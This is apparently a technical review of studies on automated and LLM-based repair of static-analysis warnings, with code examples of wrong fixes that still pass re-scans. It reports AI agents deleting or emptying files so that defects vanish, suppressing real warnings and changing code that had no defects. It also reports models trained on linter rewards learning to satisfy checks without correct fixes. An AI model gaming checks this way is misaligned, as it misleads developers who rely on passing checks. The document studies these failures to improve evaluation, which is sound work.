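Tests depend less on opinion, but their results need to be interpreted just as carefully. In *On the need to perform comprehensive evaluations of automated program repair benchmarks*, Liyanage, Licorish and colleagues (2025) tested Sorald, a tool that applies hand-written templates to fix violations of 30 SonarQube rules. Sorald uses no language model, so newer models don't make its results out of date. SonarQube reported 3,529 violations of these rules in 2,393 files of Java code from Stack Overflow answers. Sorald's edits removed 3,423 of these violations (97%).

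That count may be slightly too high, because Liyanage and colleagues matched violations by line number and Sorald also reformats code. They acknowledge this and say they addressed it with several further checks.

To find out whether the code still worked, they used EvoSuite, a program that generates unit tests from existing code. It produced 8,212 tests that passed on the original files. On the repaired files, 1,962 of these failed, or 24%. It would be easy to conclude that Sorald changed the output of a quarter of the code, but the reasons for the failures are quite different:

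| Why the test failed | Tests | Share of all 8,212 |
|---|---|---|
| It tried to use something that was now private | 1,694 | 20.6% |
| It needed a class whose file no longer compiled | 189 | 2.3% |
| The code ran but didn't do what the test expected | 78 | 0.9% |
| Simulation error | 1 | below 0.1% |

Most of the access errors come from following one rule, S1118, which accounted for 1,684 of the violations. Under this rule, a class containing only static methods shouldn't have a public constructor, since nobody needs to create an object of that class. Sorald adds an empty private constructor, so any generated test that creates such an object fails, as it would after almost any fix that follows the rule. The edit also breaks any other code that creates objects of the class or extends it, but a snippet from Stack Overflow often doesn't include that code.

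The missing classes count as failures because Sorald left 61 files, or 2.5%, unable to compile. A build would have caught all of them.

That leaves 78 tests in which the behaviour differed, about 1.2% of those that could still run. In 59 of them, the test expected an error that the repaired code no longer raised, sometimes because Sorald had deleted the code. A changed result isn't always a mistake, because EvoSuite's tests record what the old code did, including its bugs. For instance, rule S2184 concerns calculations in which Java drops the fraction when it divides two whole numbers. A correct fix changes the result, so a test that recorded the old result will fail. The 24% is also a share of tests, not fixes, and a single private constructor can make several tests fail.

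Liyanage and colleagues also looked for new warnings, using 673 SonarQube rules, and counted 2,120. Two people checked a sample of 326 by hand and confirmed 250 as new. At that rate, there were roughly 1,600 new warnings in total, or about one for every two that Sorald cleared. Nearly all concern style and maintainability, such as the placement of brackets, and SonarQube classed only 32 of the original 2,120 as bugs. Still, a re-scan that allows no new warnings would have rejected many of the edits behind the 97%.

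*LintEval* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of newer models. It uses 13,061 short solutions to programming-contest problems in C++, Python and Java, with an average of 13 linter warnings each. Each original program passed all of its problem's 50 to 200 tests. Each model received a program with its warnings and had one attempt to clear them without changing what the program did. Of the programs GPT-5.2 edited, 67.1% still passed their tests, compared with 68.3% for GPT-5.4-mini.

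The models cleared almost as large a share of the warnings in the programs they broke as in the programs that still worked. GPT-5.2 reduced the number of warnings by 87.8% in the working programs and 86.8% in the broken ones. For GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 90.4% and 89.2%. Someone who only re-scanned the programs with the linter would have had almost no way to tell which ones were broken.

Deng and colleagues did not limit the comparison to programs that had passed a re-scan, and the models could neither run the tests nor try again, so this result does not show that a third of passing fixes are wrong. Each result also covers about a dozen edits. If each edit independently had a 3% chance of breaking the program, 12 or 13 edits would break about a third of the programs. This rough calculation shows how a low error rate per warning can become a high one per file.

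By contrast, Gonçalves and Maia saw no broken behaviour in their study, *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Iterative LLM-Based Improvements*, presented in September 2025. They had GPT-4-mini and Gemini edit three Java libraries, Apache Commons Lang, Apache Commons IO and Google Guava, in up to five rounds of edits and SonarQube scans. In Commons Lang, the edits removed 59% of the warnings on average. The libraries have test suites, but the pipeline handled one file at a time and couldn't easily run them, so Gonçalves and Maia read samples of the changes and ran the edited methods where possible. They acknowledge that this can miss regressions. It would probably miss a fault that appears on only a few inputs, so their result is weak evidence that the fixes were safe.

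### Fixes that had also passed a build and tests

CodeCureAgent, running on GPT-4.1 mini, had the lowest nonzero rate of wrong fixes, about 3%. Its fixes had to pass a build, a re-scan and the project's tests. One of its authors checked 291 warnings by hand and found that the agent had classified 267 correctly. Its results for 259 of those 267 had passed the checks, and the author judged 251 correct and 8 wrong.

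The author found eight of the 259 results wrong, or 3.1%. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be between 1.6% and 6%. All eight were among the 178 approved repairs of real problems, where the rate was 4.5%. The other 81 results were suppressions of false alarms, and the author found nothing wrong with them. The 4.5% rate is therefore the fairer comparison for a tool that only makes repairs.

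Both figures leave out the 24 warnings that the agent misclassified, because the author didn't judge how it handled them. In 19 of these cases the agent suppressed a warning about a real problem, which is a spurious fix. The checks accepted all but one of the agent's 304 suppressions in the full set of 1,000, so at least 18 of these 19 must have passed. In the other five cases the agent tried to repair code that had nothing wrong with it, and the results may or may not have been harmful. With all 24 cases included, between 9% and 11% of the approved results were wrong.

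Most of these extra errors do less harm than a bad repair, because suppressing a code smell warning doesn't change how the program runs. But suppressing a warning about a vulnerability is much more serious.

Stronger models may not remove all of these mistakes. Joos and colleagues attribute 11 of the 24 misclassifications to the model ignoring evidence it had already collected, which a better model should do less often. In another 11 cases, the agent had too little information, usually because SonarQube's documentation of the rule was sparse or imprecise.

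The inspection is limited because one person did it, and that person had helped build the tool, although the authors discussed unclear cases. It also covered one warning per rule, which gives a rare rule as much weight as a common one, so the error rate on an ordinary backlog of warnings could be higher or lower.

Joos and colleagues also ran the tools CORE, Sorald and iSMELL on the same 1,000 warnings. iSMELL asks a language model for a single fix and doesn't check it. CORE and iSMELL used GPT-4.1 mini, as CodeCureAgent did, so the model can't explain the differences between their results and CodeCureAgent's.

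| Tool | Warnings with a fix | Warnings with a fix that passed build, re-scan and tests | Correct results in 21 cases inspected by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeCureAgent | 1,000 | 968 | 20 |
| CORE | 926 | 676 | 14 |
| iSMELL | 1,000 | 628 | 13 |
| Sorald | 55 | 43 | 16 |

CORE could offer up to ten fixes per warning and needed only one to pass, but none passed for 250 of the 926 warnings (27%). For iSMELL, the figure was 37%. The combined checks rejected these fixes, so these figures don't measure how many passing fixes were wrong.

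The last column covers only warnings under rules that Sorald supports. With 21 cases, the differences between Sorald, CORE and iSMELL mean little. CodeCureAgent's lead is larger, partly because it recognises false alarms, while the other tools try to repair every warning. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages iSMELL, which was designed for three particular code smells and which Joos and colleagues had to adapt.

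### Fixes by models from late 2026

*Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) gives the most recent figures, from November. Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests to ten open-source projects. Most broke a rule specific to the project, such as that code handling data must not import code handling web pages. Three of Anthropic's models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1, from smallest to largest, worked on each pull request five times in each set-up, for 125 runs per model and set-up.

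In one set-up, the agent had to review the pull request and fix any problems. In another, it received findings from CodeAssure, a commercial checker, and could try once more if any remained. CodeAssure normally also reports when an agent has deleted a file that the pull request added. Wynter repeated the runs with this check switched off, and those runs are the closest to an ordinary re-scan.

A separate scoring program decided whether the planted defects had gone. Wynter then looked for runs in which they had gone for a bad reason, because the agent had deleted or emptied a new file, removed the feature in some other way or left code that didn't compile. As a share of all runs in which the defects had gone, these come to:

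| Set-up | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 16 of 48 (33%) | 33 of 90 (37%) | 44 of 100 (44%) |
| Checker, deletion check off | 41 of 108 (38%) | 34 of 121 (28%) | 19 of 125 (15%) |
| Checker, deletion check on | 28 of 114 (25%) | 7 of 120 (6%) | 9 of 125 (7%) |

With the deletion check off, Fable removed the defects in every run, but the fix was wrong in 15% of them. In 17 of those 19 runs, it had deleted or emptied a file. Without a checker, it deleted or emptied a file in 44 runs, more often than either smaller model.

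The agents had no compiler, and a normal build would have caught some of these errors. Fable's nine failures in the last row were all rewrites in the same project, and none of them compiled. The table may also miss some errors because Wynter didn't run the projects' tests, so a repair that compiled and kept its feature could still be wrong.

These percentages probably don't apply to SonarQube or CodeQL warnings. The planted defects were usually in newly added files, which an agent can delete without breaking older code. Nine free analysers, including SonarQube, found only 8 of the 31 defects with their standard settings, so most of the defects are not the kind of problem such tools report. Wynter works for the company that makes CodeAssure, but the scoring program doesn't use the checker, and every run's result is public.

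Five other pull requests contained no defects. When the models reviewed them without a checker, Haiku changed the code in 16 of 25 runs, and Sonnet and Fable each changed it in all 25. Fable deleted the new feature in five of its runs. With the checker, which reported nothing, no model changed the code. The instructions also differed, because agents without the checker had to look for problems, while agents with it only had to fix reported findings. Wynter suggests that the agents took a request to fix any problems as a sign that there were some. An agent given a false alarm is in much the same position, but with a more specific mistaken hint.

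### Why the rates differ

Side by side, the headline figures turn out to measure different things:

| Source | Model | Checks the fix had passed | What counted as wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wadhwa and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | One CodeQL check | A developer rejected it | 55% of revisions |
| Liyanage and colleagues | None | None; 97% of target warnings gone | A generated test failed | 24% of tests |
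| Deng and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | None; about 87% fewer warnings | A contest test failed | 33% of programs |
| Wynter | Fable 5.1 | Planted defects gone | Feature removed or code didn't compile | 15% of runs |
| Joos and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini | Build, re-scan and tests | An author judged it wrong | 3% of results, or 9–11% with misclassified warnings |
| Gonçalves and Maia | GPT-4-mini, Gemini | None; repeated SonarQube scans | Visible breakage | None seen |

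The effect of the checks is the easiest to isolate, because the comparison on 1,000 warnings kept the model and the warnings the same. The build, re-scan and tests rejected about a quarter of CORE's results and more than a third of iSMELL's. Some of the revisions that developers rejected in CORE's original test would also have failed these checks, but others, such as renamed variables and needless optimisations, would have passed because they don't break the build or the tests.

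The effect of the model is less clear. CodeCureAgent's 3% came two years after CORE's 55%, but the two studies also differ in programming language, analyser, checks and judges, so the improvement can't be attributed to newer models alone. Wynter's table allows a better comparison, and there the effect of model size depends on the set-up. The share of bad runs fell from 38% for the smallest model to 15% for the largest when the checker reported exactly what was wrong, but rose from 33% to 44% when there was no checker. Both trends are uncertain because the study used only 25 pull requests, but the second is a reason not to assume that a stronger model solves the problem.

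Training a model to pass static analysis can make this problem worse. In *BitsAI-Fix*, Li, Long and colleagues (2025) describe a ByteDance model that earned 0.3 points in training if its edit compiled and another 0.7 if the linter's warning disappeared. They report that such a model tends to produce edits that satisfy the compiler and the linter rather than correct ones. They therefore added a second stage, in which most of the reward depends on how closely an edit resembles one that a developer had accepted. The finished tool was about 85% accurate in production by the company's own measure. A model trained only on the first reward would get better at passing a re-scan, but its passing fixes wouldn't necessarily be right more often.

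Retrying can also raise the share of passing fixes that are wrong. In an invented example, a tool handles 100 easy warnings, where each attempt has a 90% chance of being correct and a 2% chance of being wrong but passing, and 100 hard ones, where both chances are 10%. After one attempt per warning, an average of 112 fixes pass, and 12 of them (11%) are wrong. If the tool retries until every warning has a passing fix, about 52 of the 200 fixes (26%) are wrong. The example ignores that a real agent learns something from each failure. But when retrying raises a tool's pass rate, the additional fixes are for the warnings that are hardest for it, so they deserve a closer look than fixes that passed on the first attempt.

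The definition of "wrong" can change the measured error rate several-fold. In the Sorald tests, the rate is 24% if every failure counts, about 3% if access errors are excluded, and about 1% if only changed behaviour counts. A team measuring its own tool therefore needs to decide whether an unneeded edit or a suppressed smell counts as wrong before inspecting a random sample of its passing fixes. If a sample of 59 contains no wrong fixes, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than one in twenty of the tool's passing fixes are wrong.

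## What the wrong fixes look like

Fixes that pass static analysis can be wrong in a fairly small number of ways, most of which leave a sign in the diff, the list of lines that an edit removes and adds. Many of the examples below come from Sorald's templates or from language models of 2023 and 2024. Newer models may make these mistakes less often, but most of the mistakes will still pass a re-scan.

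### The edit satisfies the rule but not its purpose

Wadhwa and colleagues explain their repair tool CORE with a Python class called `PersistentDict`. It extends Python's built-in dictionary, `dict`, with two attributes, `_filename` and `_transact`. The class inherits `__eq__`, the method behind `==`, from `dict`, which compares only the contents. CodeQL warns that comparisons ignore the new attributes. A minimal version of the class, with a wrong fix of the kind they describe, looks like this:

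```python
# Before
class PersistentDict(dict):
    def __init__(self, filename, contents):
        super().__init__(contents)
        self._filename = filename
        self._transact = False

# Added by the fix
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return (self._filename == other._filename
                and self._transact == other._transact)
```

The new method compares the new attributes and nothing else:

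| Dictionaries compared | `==` before | `==` after | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"tea": 3}` in `a.db`, `{"tea": 3}` in `b.db` | True | False | False |
| `{"tea": 3}` in `a.db`, `{"tea": 4}` in `a.db` | False | True | False |

The edit fixes the case in the first row, which CodeQL warned about. The case in the second row worked before the edit and is now wrong. A program that saves a dictionary only when it differs from the last saved copy would stop saving price changes. Comparing a `PersistentDict` with an ordinary dictionary now raises an error, because an ordinary dictionary has no `_filename`.

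CodeQL accepts the edit because the rule only checks whether the class has its own `__eq__`, not what the method compares. GitHub's *`__eq__` not overridden when adding attributes* just recommends overriding the method. The sample fix on that page does call the parent's `__eq__`, but it uses `=` instead of `==`, which is a syntax error. CORE's prompt included an instruction to check the inherited attributes too, but Wadhwa and colleagues still list the missing parent call among the mistakes they want to keep from reaching developers.

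Adding `super().__eq__(other)` to the conditions makes both rows of the table right, but GitHub mentions that the class should also define `__ne__`, the method behind `!=`. Otherwise the class inherits `dict`'s `__ne__`, which compares only contents, so `==` and `!=` both give False for two dictionaries with the same contents in different files.

One sign of a wrong fix in a diff is a new method that overrides an inherited one and never calls it. This is sometimes deliberate, but the new method then has to do everything the parent's version did.

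Another edit of this kind got through a project's tests as well. Nunes, Nadi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Fixing Maintainability Issues in Real-World Projects*, gave SonarQube warnings from ten Java projects to two language models, GitHub's Copilot Chat and Meta's Llama 3.1. One warning concerned a parameter that a method never used. Llama kept the parameter and wrote code that used it. An invented equivalent is:

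```java
// Before: "prefix" is unused
String label(String prefix, String name) { return name; }

// After
String label(String prefix, String name) { return prefix + name; }
```

The fix clears the warning by using the previously unused parameter. Nunes and colleagues suggest that the tests passed because the parameter may always be blank during testing. Any caller that passes a non-blank value gets a different result than before. The sign of this kind of wrong fix is a diff that starts using code it should have removed to satisfy the rule.

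### The edit changes something else as well

Wadhwa and colleagues also describe revisions that get `__eq__` right but rewrite `__hash__` for no reason. Python uses an object's hash, a number computed from the object, to find it in a set or among a dictionary's keys. Suppose `PersistentDict` computes its hash from the file name, and the fix adds the contents:

```python
# Before
def __hash__(self):
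    return hash(self._filename)

# After
def __hash__(self):
    return hash((self._filename, tuple(self.items())))
```

Equal objects must have equal hashes, and an object's hash must not change while the object is in a set. The old method meets both conditions, because two equal dictionaries have the same file name and that name doesn't change. The new method meets neither. If a program puts the dictionary `prices` in a set called `open_files` and then changes the price of tea, `prices in open_files` gives False, although the set still contains it. Two equal dictionaries also get different hashes if their entries were added in a different order.

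The rule behind the original warning does not check hashing. CodeQL has a separate rule, described in GitHub's *Inconsistent equality and hashing*, for classes that define their own equality but no hash. This class defines both.

Sometimes, though, a fix that adds `__eq__` also needs to change `__hash__`. GitHub notes that in Python 3, a class that defines `__eq__` without `__hash__` becomes unhashable. If a subclass had been using its parent's hash, adding only `__eq__` makes the program fail the next time it puts an instance in a set. A reviewer therefore has to check, for each changed line, whether the fix would be incomplete without it.

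Small edits can also change a program's behavior, even when they look cosmetic. When Nunes and colleagues asked Llama to merge some nested conditions, it also replaced the fallback value, a variable called `sawNewlines`, with the constant `false`, and a test failed. CORE's instructions for judging revisions allow a model to rewrite `a = a + 1` as `a += 1`, which is harmless for ordinary numbers. But if `a` is a list, `a = a + [1]` creates a new list, while `a += [1]` changes the existing one for every part of the program that shares it.

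### The edit makes a choice that nobody stated

Some warnings have several reasonable fixes that behave differently, and the rule has no preference among them. GitHub's *Unguarded next in generator* has an example in which a Python function goes through a list of files and separates the first line of each from the rest. It is a generator, a function that hands over its results one at a time. Shortened and with different names, the code before and after the recommended fix is:

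```python
# Before
def split_first_row(files):
    for f in files:
        rows = iter(f)
        top = next(rows)
        yield top, list(rows)

# After
def split_first_row(files):
    for f in files:
        rows = iter(f)
        try:
            top = next(rows)
        except StopIteration:
            continue
        yield top, list(rows)
```

If a generator calls `next` on an empty file, `next` raises `StopIteration`. In older versions of Python, the loop reading from the generator treated this as the normal end of the results. Angelico and van Rossum (2014) argued in *PEP 479* that an unexpected exception should produce a noisy error rather than subtly different behaviour. Python 3.7 and later apply their proposal everywhere, so a `StopIteration` that escapes a generator becomes a `RuntimeError`.

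GitHub's example has four files, of which the third is empty. The outcome depends on the Python version and on what the fix does in the `except` block:

| Version of the code | Files processed | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Original, Python 3.6 or earlier | 1 and 2 | No error |
| Original, Python 3.7 or later | 1 and 2 | `RuntimeError` |
| Fix with `continue` | 1, 2 and 4 | No error |
| Fix with `return` | 1 and 2 | No error |
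| Fix that raises an error about the empty file | 1 and 2 | An error that explains the problem |

All three fixes handle `StopIteration`, as the rule requires. The version with `return` is the worst here because it brings back the silent loss of file 4 that the change to Python was meant to expose. Angelico and van Rossum use `return` in their advice on updating old code, but for generators that should stop when their input runs out.

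Whether `continue` is right depends on why a file might be empty. The program can safely skip a log from a day with no activity. But if a failed upload left the file empty, the original program would have stopped on a current version of Python, while the fixed one produces an incomplete report without raising an error. In a diff, this kind of fix appears as an `except` or `catch` block that skips an item, returns early or fills in a default value without recording that it did so.

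### The edit deletes the code

When Liyanage and colleagues looked into the failed tests, they found that Sorald sometimes removed everything in a file, which left nothing for SonarQube to flag. They note that earlier researchers had treated deletion as an acceptable repair, and it is acceptable when the code is truly unused. Wynter's experiments showed that recent agents also delete working code.

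An emptied file is easy to spot, but a missing condition is not. Nunes and colleagues give an example from jsoup, a Java library that reads web pages. SonarQube had objected to two branches with the same code. Simplified, Llama's edit was:

```java
// Before
if (t.isEndTag() && isOneOf(t, BeforeHtmlToHead)) {
    return anythingElse(t, tb);
} else if (t.isEndTag()) {
    return reportError(t);
} else {
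    return anythingElse(t, tb);
}

// After
if (t.isEndTag()) {
    return reportError(t);
} else {
    return anythingElse(t, tb);
}
```

The fix merges the two identical branches, so the rule no longer reports a violation. But the first branch exempted the closing tags listed in `BeforeHtmlToHead`, and these now fall into the branch that reports an error. A correct fix would keep the check for those tags but negate it, so that the error branch applies only to closing tags not on the list.

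Reviewers can look for a flagged line that the fix deleted without replacing. If the line contained a condition, it helps to pick an input that met the condition and follow it through the new code.

### The edit breaks code that uses the class

Many rules restrict how other code may use a class or a variable. An analyser can check that the restriction is there without checking whether anyone relied on the old freedom. The private constructors that Sorald adds for rule S1118 are an example, because Sorald doesn't look for subclasses first:

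```java
// Before: S1118
public class Geometry {
    public static double square(double x) { return x * x; }
}
class Circle extends Geometry { }

// After
public class Geometry {
    private Geometry() { }
    public static double square(double x) { return x * x; }
}
class Circle extends Geometry { }   // no longer compiles
```

Java creates a `Circle` by first calling the constructor of `Geometry`, which `Circle` may no longer do.

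Rule S1444 objects to public static variables that any part of the program can change. Sorald makes them `final`, so that nothing can change them after their first value:

```java
// Before: S1444
public static int timeout = 30;
public static void main(String[] args) {
    if (args.length > 0) timeout = Integer.parseInt(args[0]);
}

// After: the assignment in main no longer compiles
public static final int timeout = 30;
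```

Sorald made the same change to variables that had no initial value, and Java rejects that too. If the program needs to change the value, a better fix is to make the variable private and add a method that sets it.

In tests by Nunes and colleagues, most attempts to remove an unused parameter didn't compile, because the models changed the method's parameter list but not the calls to the method in other files.

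A build finds all of these errors in code that is part of the same build, but not in another company's program that uses the library. It also misses errors in code that looks up a class by name at runtime and then creates an object of it, as many Java frameworks do. If the fix made the constructor private, the failure may not appear until the program tries to create the object. Words such as `private` and `final` in the added lines, or a changed parameter list, are a reason to search for every use of the affected name, including outside the project.

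Sorald's other compile errors were cruder. It removed imports that the code still needed, deleted a variable's declaration but left some of its uses, and moved lines above the declarations they depended on. It sometimes deleted the space between a modifier and a variable's name, which changed the name.

### The edit breaks the link to outside data

The public field `_number` in the Gerrit client library is a case where a wrong fix could compile and pass the re-scan. Leaving one line out of the fix that Joos and colleagues published gives the wrong version below, which is a constructed example:

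```java
// Before: S1104
public int _number;

// Published fix (setter not shown)
@SerializedName("_number")
private int number;
public int getNumber() { return number; }

// Constructed wrong fix (setter not shown)
private int number;
public int getNumber() { return number; }
```

Gerrit's server describes each change to a project in JSON, with an entry such as `"_number": 4711`. A library called Gson reads these entries. According to Adobe's copy of Gson's documentation, *Annotation Type SerializedName*, the annotation that keeps the old name overrides even a general naming policy in the program. Without the annotation, Gson finds no entry for the renamed field and, without raising an error, leaves the field at its default value, which is 0 for a whole number in Java.

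| Version | Entry that Gson looks for | Result of `getNumber()` |
|---|---|---|
| Published fix | `_number` | 4711 |
| Constructed wrong fix | `number` | 0 |

The wrong fix would also affect `ChangesRestClient.java`, which the published fix edits too. The library uses `info.getNumber()` there to select a change on the server. With the wrong fix, the library would request change 0, whatever the server had sent.

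S1104 doesn't flag any of this, because the field is private, the access methods have acceptable names, and the link to the JSON text exists only in the name. A test might not catch the error either. One test the agent updated reads a number from a list of changes and compares it with the number of a change object. Both numbers would be 0, so the comparison itself would succeed. A test that reads a saved server response and checks for exactly 4711 would fail and reveal the error.

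Sorald's fix for rule S2057 creates a similar risk for stored data. The rule requires a version number, `serialVersionUID`, in classes whose objects Java can write to a file, and Sorald always sets it to 1. If a class has no such number, Java computes one from the structure of the class and stores it with each object. After the fix, the stored number no longer matches the one in the class, so Java can't load the old files. SonarQube reported these edits as new warnings under S4926, its rule against setting the number blindly.

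A fix may be wrong if it renames a field in a class that a library fills in, or changes a name or number that also appears in files, messages or databases.

### The edit changes results or hides errors

Some fixes have to change a result, which makes a wrong change harder to recognise. Rule S2184 flags whole-number divisions that lose the fraction, and Sorald fixes them by adding the suffix `f` to the first number. The statement `float share = 2 / 3` then stores about 0.667 instead of 0, as the rule intends.

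A `float` keeps only about seven significant digits, however. With larger numbers the same edit can turn a right answer into a wrong one, as in the second row of this invented example:

| Calculation | Result before | Result with `f` | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `2 / 3` | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| `268435695 / 17` | 15,790,335 | 15,790,334 | 15,790,335 |

The nearest `float` to 268,435,695 is 268,435,680, and dividing that by 17 gives slightly more than 15,790,334. The suffix `d`, for the more precise type `double`, avoids the error if the program converts the result to `float` only at the end. The suffix `f` passes a re-scan that covers only rule S2184, but a re-scan that includes S2164 reports arithmetic on `float` values as a new warning.

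The full rule set also exposed a mistake with locks, which keep two threads from running the same code at once. Rule S1860 prohibits using a string as a lock, so Sorald replaces the string with a new object. In one case it marked the new lock `volatile` instead of `final`, which allows the program to replace the lock while a thread is still holding it. SonarQube reported this mistake under a different rule, S3077.

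Errors that stop appearing are harder for an analyser to notice. Rule S1132 asks programmers to put fixed text on the left of a comparison, because calling a method on a missing value, `null` in Java, raises an error. Sorald swaps the two sides. In this invented example, the swap opens a page that the old code kept closed:

```java
// Before: S1132
if (!role.equals("guest")) { openAdminPage(); }

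// After
if (!"guest".equals(role)) { openAdminPage(); }
```

If `role` is `null`, the first version stops with an error. The second opens the page, because `null` is not equal to "guest". The edit follows the rule exactly and is a good one wherever a missing value should count as different, but here it removes an error that happened to protect the page.

Removing an unused variable can have the same effect when computing its value also checked the input:

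```java
// Before: S1481, "port" is unused
void setPort(String text) {
    int port = Integer.parseInt(text);
    this.portText = text;
}

// After
void setPort(String text) {
    this.portText = text;
}
```

The original code throws a `NumberFormatException` on the text `80a`, but the new version stores it. A correct fix would remove the variable but keep the call to `parseInt`. Liyanage and colleagues found tests that check for this exception and several others, including `FileNotFoundException` and `ArithmeticException`.

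The Java compiler catches some of these wrong fixes. Java requires programs to deal explicitly with "checked" exceptions, such as `FileNotFoundException`. If an edit removes the only statement that could raise such an exception but leaves its `catch` block, the code doesn't compile, as happened with some of Sorald's edits. `NumberFormatException` is not a checked exception, so the code still compiles after the same kind of edit. A reviewer can look in the diff for a deleted assignment with a function call on its right-hand side.

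### The edit repairs a false alarm

The false alarm in Nukkit concerned a field called `enchantName` and came from rule S1068. Simplified, the code and the fix that the rule's documentation suggests are:

```java
// Before: S1068
@Value
class EnchantOptionData {
    private final String enchantName;
    // other fields
}

// After
@Value
class EnchantOptionData {
    // other fields
}
```

The constructor needs the `enchantName` field, though the warning looks convincing because no other line of the class mentions it. Lombok's `@Value` annotation generates that constructor with one parameter for each field. Deleting the field also removes its parameter, so a call elsewhere in the same file that passes the name no longer compiles.

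The build is a good safeguard in this case, but it doesn't catch every wrong deletion of a seemingly unused field. If only Gson reads a private field, to write it out as JSON, deleting the field causes no compile error but removes the entry from the output. An annotation on the class or field is therefore a sign that a library may use it in ways the analyser doesn't follow.

A rule can also flag an explanation as if it were code. SonarQube flags commented-out code, and in one project it flagged a comment that derived a formula for averages and cited Donald Knuth's *The Art of Computer Programming*. Nunes and colleagues report that Llama, given no example fixes, turned the comment into a new method called `previousMean` and changed the calculation. The usual fix for this rule is to delete the comment, which would not have changed the program's results but would have left the next person to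 edit the formula without the derivation.

### The edit silences a real problem

The opposite mistake is to treat a real defect as a false alarm. Rule S2885 warns about static fields that are unsafe to share between threads. In MsgViewer, where CodeCureAgent tried and failed to replace such a field, a tool could have cleared the warning with an edit like this invented one:

```java
// Before: S2885
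static SimpleDateFormat format = new SimpleDateFormat("yyyy-MM-dd");

// After
static SimpleDateFormat format = new SimpleDateFormat("yyyy-MM-dd"); // NOSONAR
```

SonarQube skips the line, but the program runs exactly as before, so its test results don't change. If two threads format dates at the same moment, one may still get the wrong date.

The diff looks just like the correct suppression in Amidst, so a reviewer has to judge the reason for suppressing the warning, and a bare `NOSONAR` doesn't give one. In Amidst, CodeCureAgent's comment described the swapped parameters as intentional, which anyone can check against the names of the two functions. The equivalent here would be a comment that only one thread ever uses the field, which a reviewer can check by searching for its uses.

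Deleting a comment can also hide a problem. SonarQube reports "TODO" notes so that someone will do the work. Nunes and colleagues gave Llama three example fixes for each rule, and the examples for this rule deleted the note. Llama mostly followed them, and its edits counted as successful fixes. One note in their material, from Google's Java formatter, is a reminder to change where the program breaks lines. Deleting it would remove the reminder without changing the line breaks.

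Copilot Chat took the rule's name, "Track uses of 'TODO' tags", literally. It left the TODO note in the formatter and added a condition that searched a program's text for the word "TODO" and then did nothing. The re-scan did catch this wrong fix, because SonarQube reported the empty condition.

### Signs and checks

| Kind of wrong fix | Sign in the diff | Check most likely to catch it |
|---|---|---|
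| Rule satisfied, purpose missed | A method replaces an inherited one without calling it, or an unused parameter gains a use | Tests of ordinary cases as well as the reported one |
| Unrelated edit | A changed line that the fix doesn't need | Line-by-line review, then a comparison of old and new behaviour |
| Unstated choice | An error handler skips an item, returns early or fills in a default | A question to someone who knows what the callers need |
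| Deletion | A flagged line or condition has gone and nothing replaces it | Tests of the feature that used it |
| Broken callers | `private`, `final` or a different parameter list | A build that includes the code that depends on the class |
| Broken link to data | A renamed field or a new version number | A test that reads real saved data and expects exact values |
| Changed results or lost errors | A number suffix, a swapped comparison or a deleted function call | Tests with very large, missing and invalid values |
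| False alarm "repaired" | Removed code that has an annotation, or a removed explanation | A decision on the warning before any edit, then a build |
| Real problem silenced | A new suppression or a deleted "TODO" note | A person who checks the stated reason |

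## Security fixes: missed vulnerabilities and code that no longer works

A clean scan is weaker evidence for a security fix than for most other fixes. When SonarQube flags a public field, the field is the whole problem, and the analyser can check whether it is still public. A vulnerability is a way for an attacker to misuse a program, and an analyser's rules cover only some of those ways. The scan may be clean because no rule covers the flaw, or because the fix moved the flaw somewhere the rules don't reach. It will also be clean if the fix removed so much code that there is nothing left to attack.

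Researchers have studied these problems mostly on code that language models wrote from scratch, not on repairs, and often with small or old models.

### Vulnerabilities without a warning

The survey by Hermann and colleagues found that most security analysers cover only a few well-known kinds of weakness, and that developers usually evaluate them on small benchmarks of their own. A published detection rate may therefore not hold for other code.

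An analyser can have a rule for a kind of weakness and still miss cases of it. In *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code*, Tang, Zhang and Cai (2026) ran CodeQL and two other analysers on 20,000 versions of real C and C++ projects, half with a known vulnerability and half with the developers' fix. CodeQL 2.25.2, the newest release they tried, reported security warnings in the relevant files of 20.7% of the vulnerable versions and 21.3% of the fixed ones.

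Static analysis gave no warning for about four in five vulnerable versions, so a clean scan after the fix would not have been evidence that the vulnerability was gone.

Even when there is a warning, it may be about something other than the vulnerability. In HAProxy, a program that distributes web traffic among servers, CodeQL 2.20 flagged a possible overflow in the line `if (unlikely(cl + c < cl))`. The developers' security fix made HAProxy reject an empty Content-Length header and left the flagged line alone, so the warning remained. A re-scan would have rejected this fix but accepted an edit that rewrote the overflow check to silence CodeQL and still allowed the empty header.

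The two percentages only approximate detection rates, because Tang and colleagues counted any security warning in the files they scored, and for some vulnerable versions the fix changed different files. Other tests also found low rates. According to *QLCoder* (2025), CodeQL 2.22.2 found 20% of a set of known vulnerabilities. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), Lunghi, Djire and colleagues tested newly generated Python programs with Semgrep and Bandit, which rely largely on pattern matching. On one benchmark, the two analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but failed the security tests.

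Tang and colleagues examined some of the missed cases in detail. Semgrep's rules mostly match calls to risky functions or short local patterns, while many of the real fixes changed how lengths, memory and program state relate. In Varnish, a web cache, the fix changed how the program tracks a message's length, including its line-ending characters. A general rule for this would need to include details of how Varnish stores its messages.

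One remedy is to write a rule for the particular vulnerability. QLCoder uses a language model to write such rules as CodeQL queries, and about half of them flagged the vulnerable version of a project but not the fixed one. Re-scanning with such a query can show whether a fix removed the flagged pattern, but a repair tool may remove the pattern without removing the flaw.

### Warnings that disappear while the flaw remains

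An edit can also leave the flaw in place but break the path that CodeQL follows from an untrusted value. This happens mainly at library functions, because CodeQL relies on hand-written summaries of how each function's result depends on its inputs, and some of these summaries are missing or incomplete.

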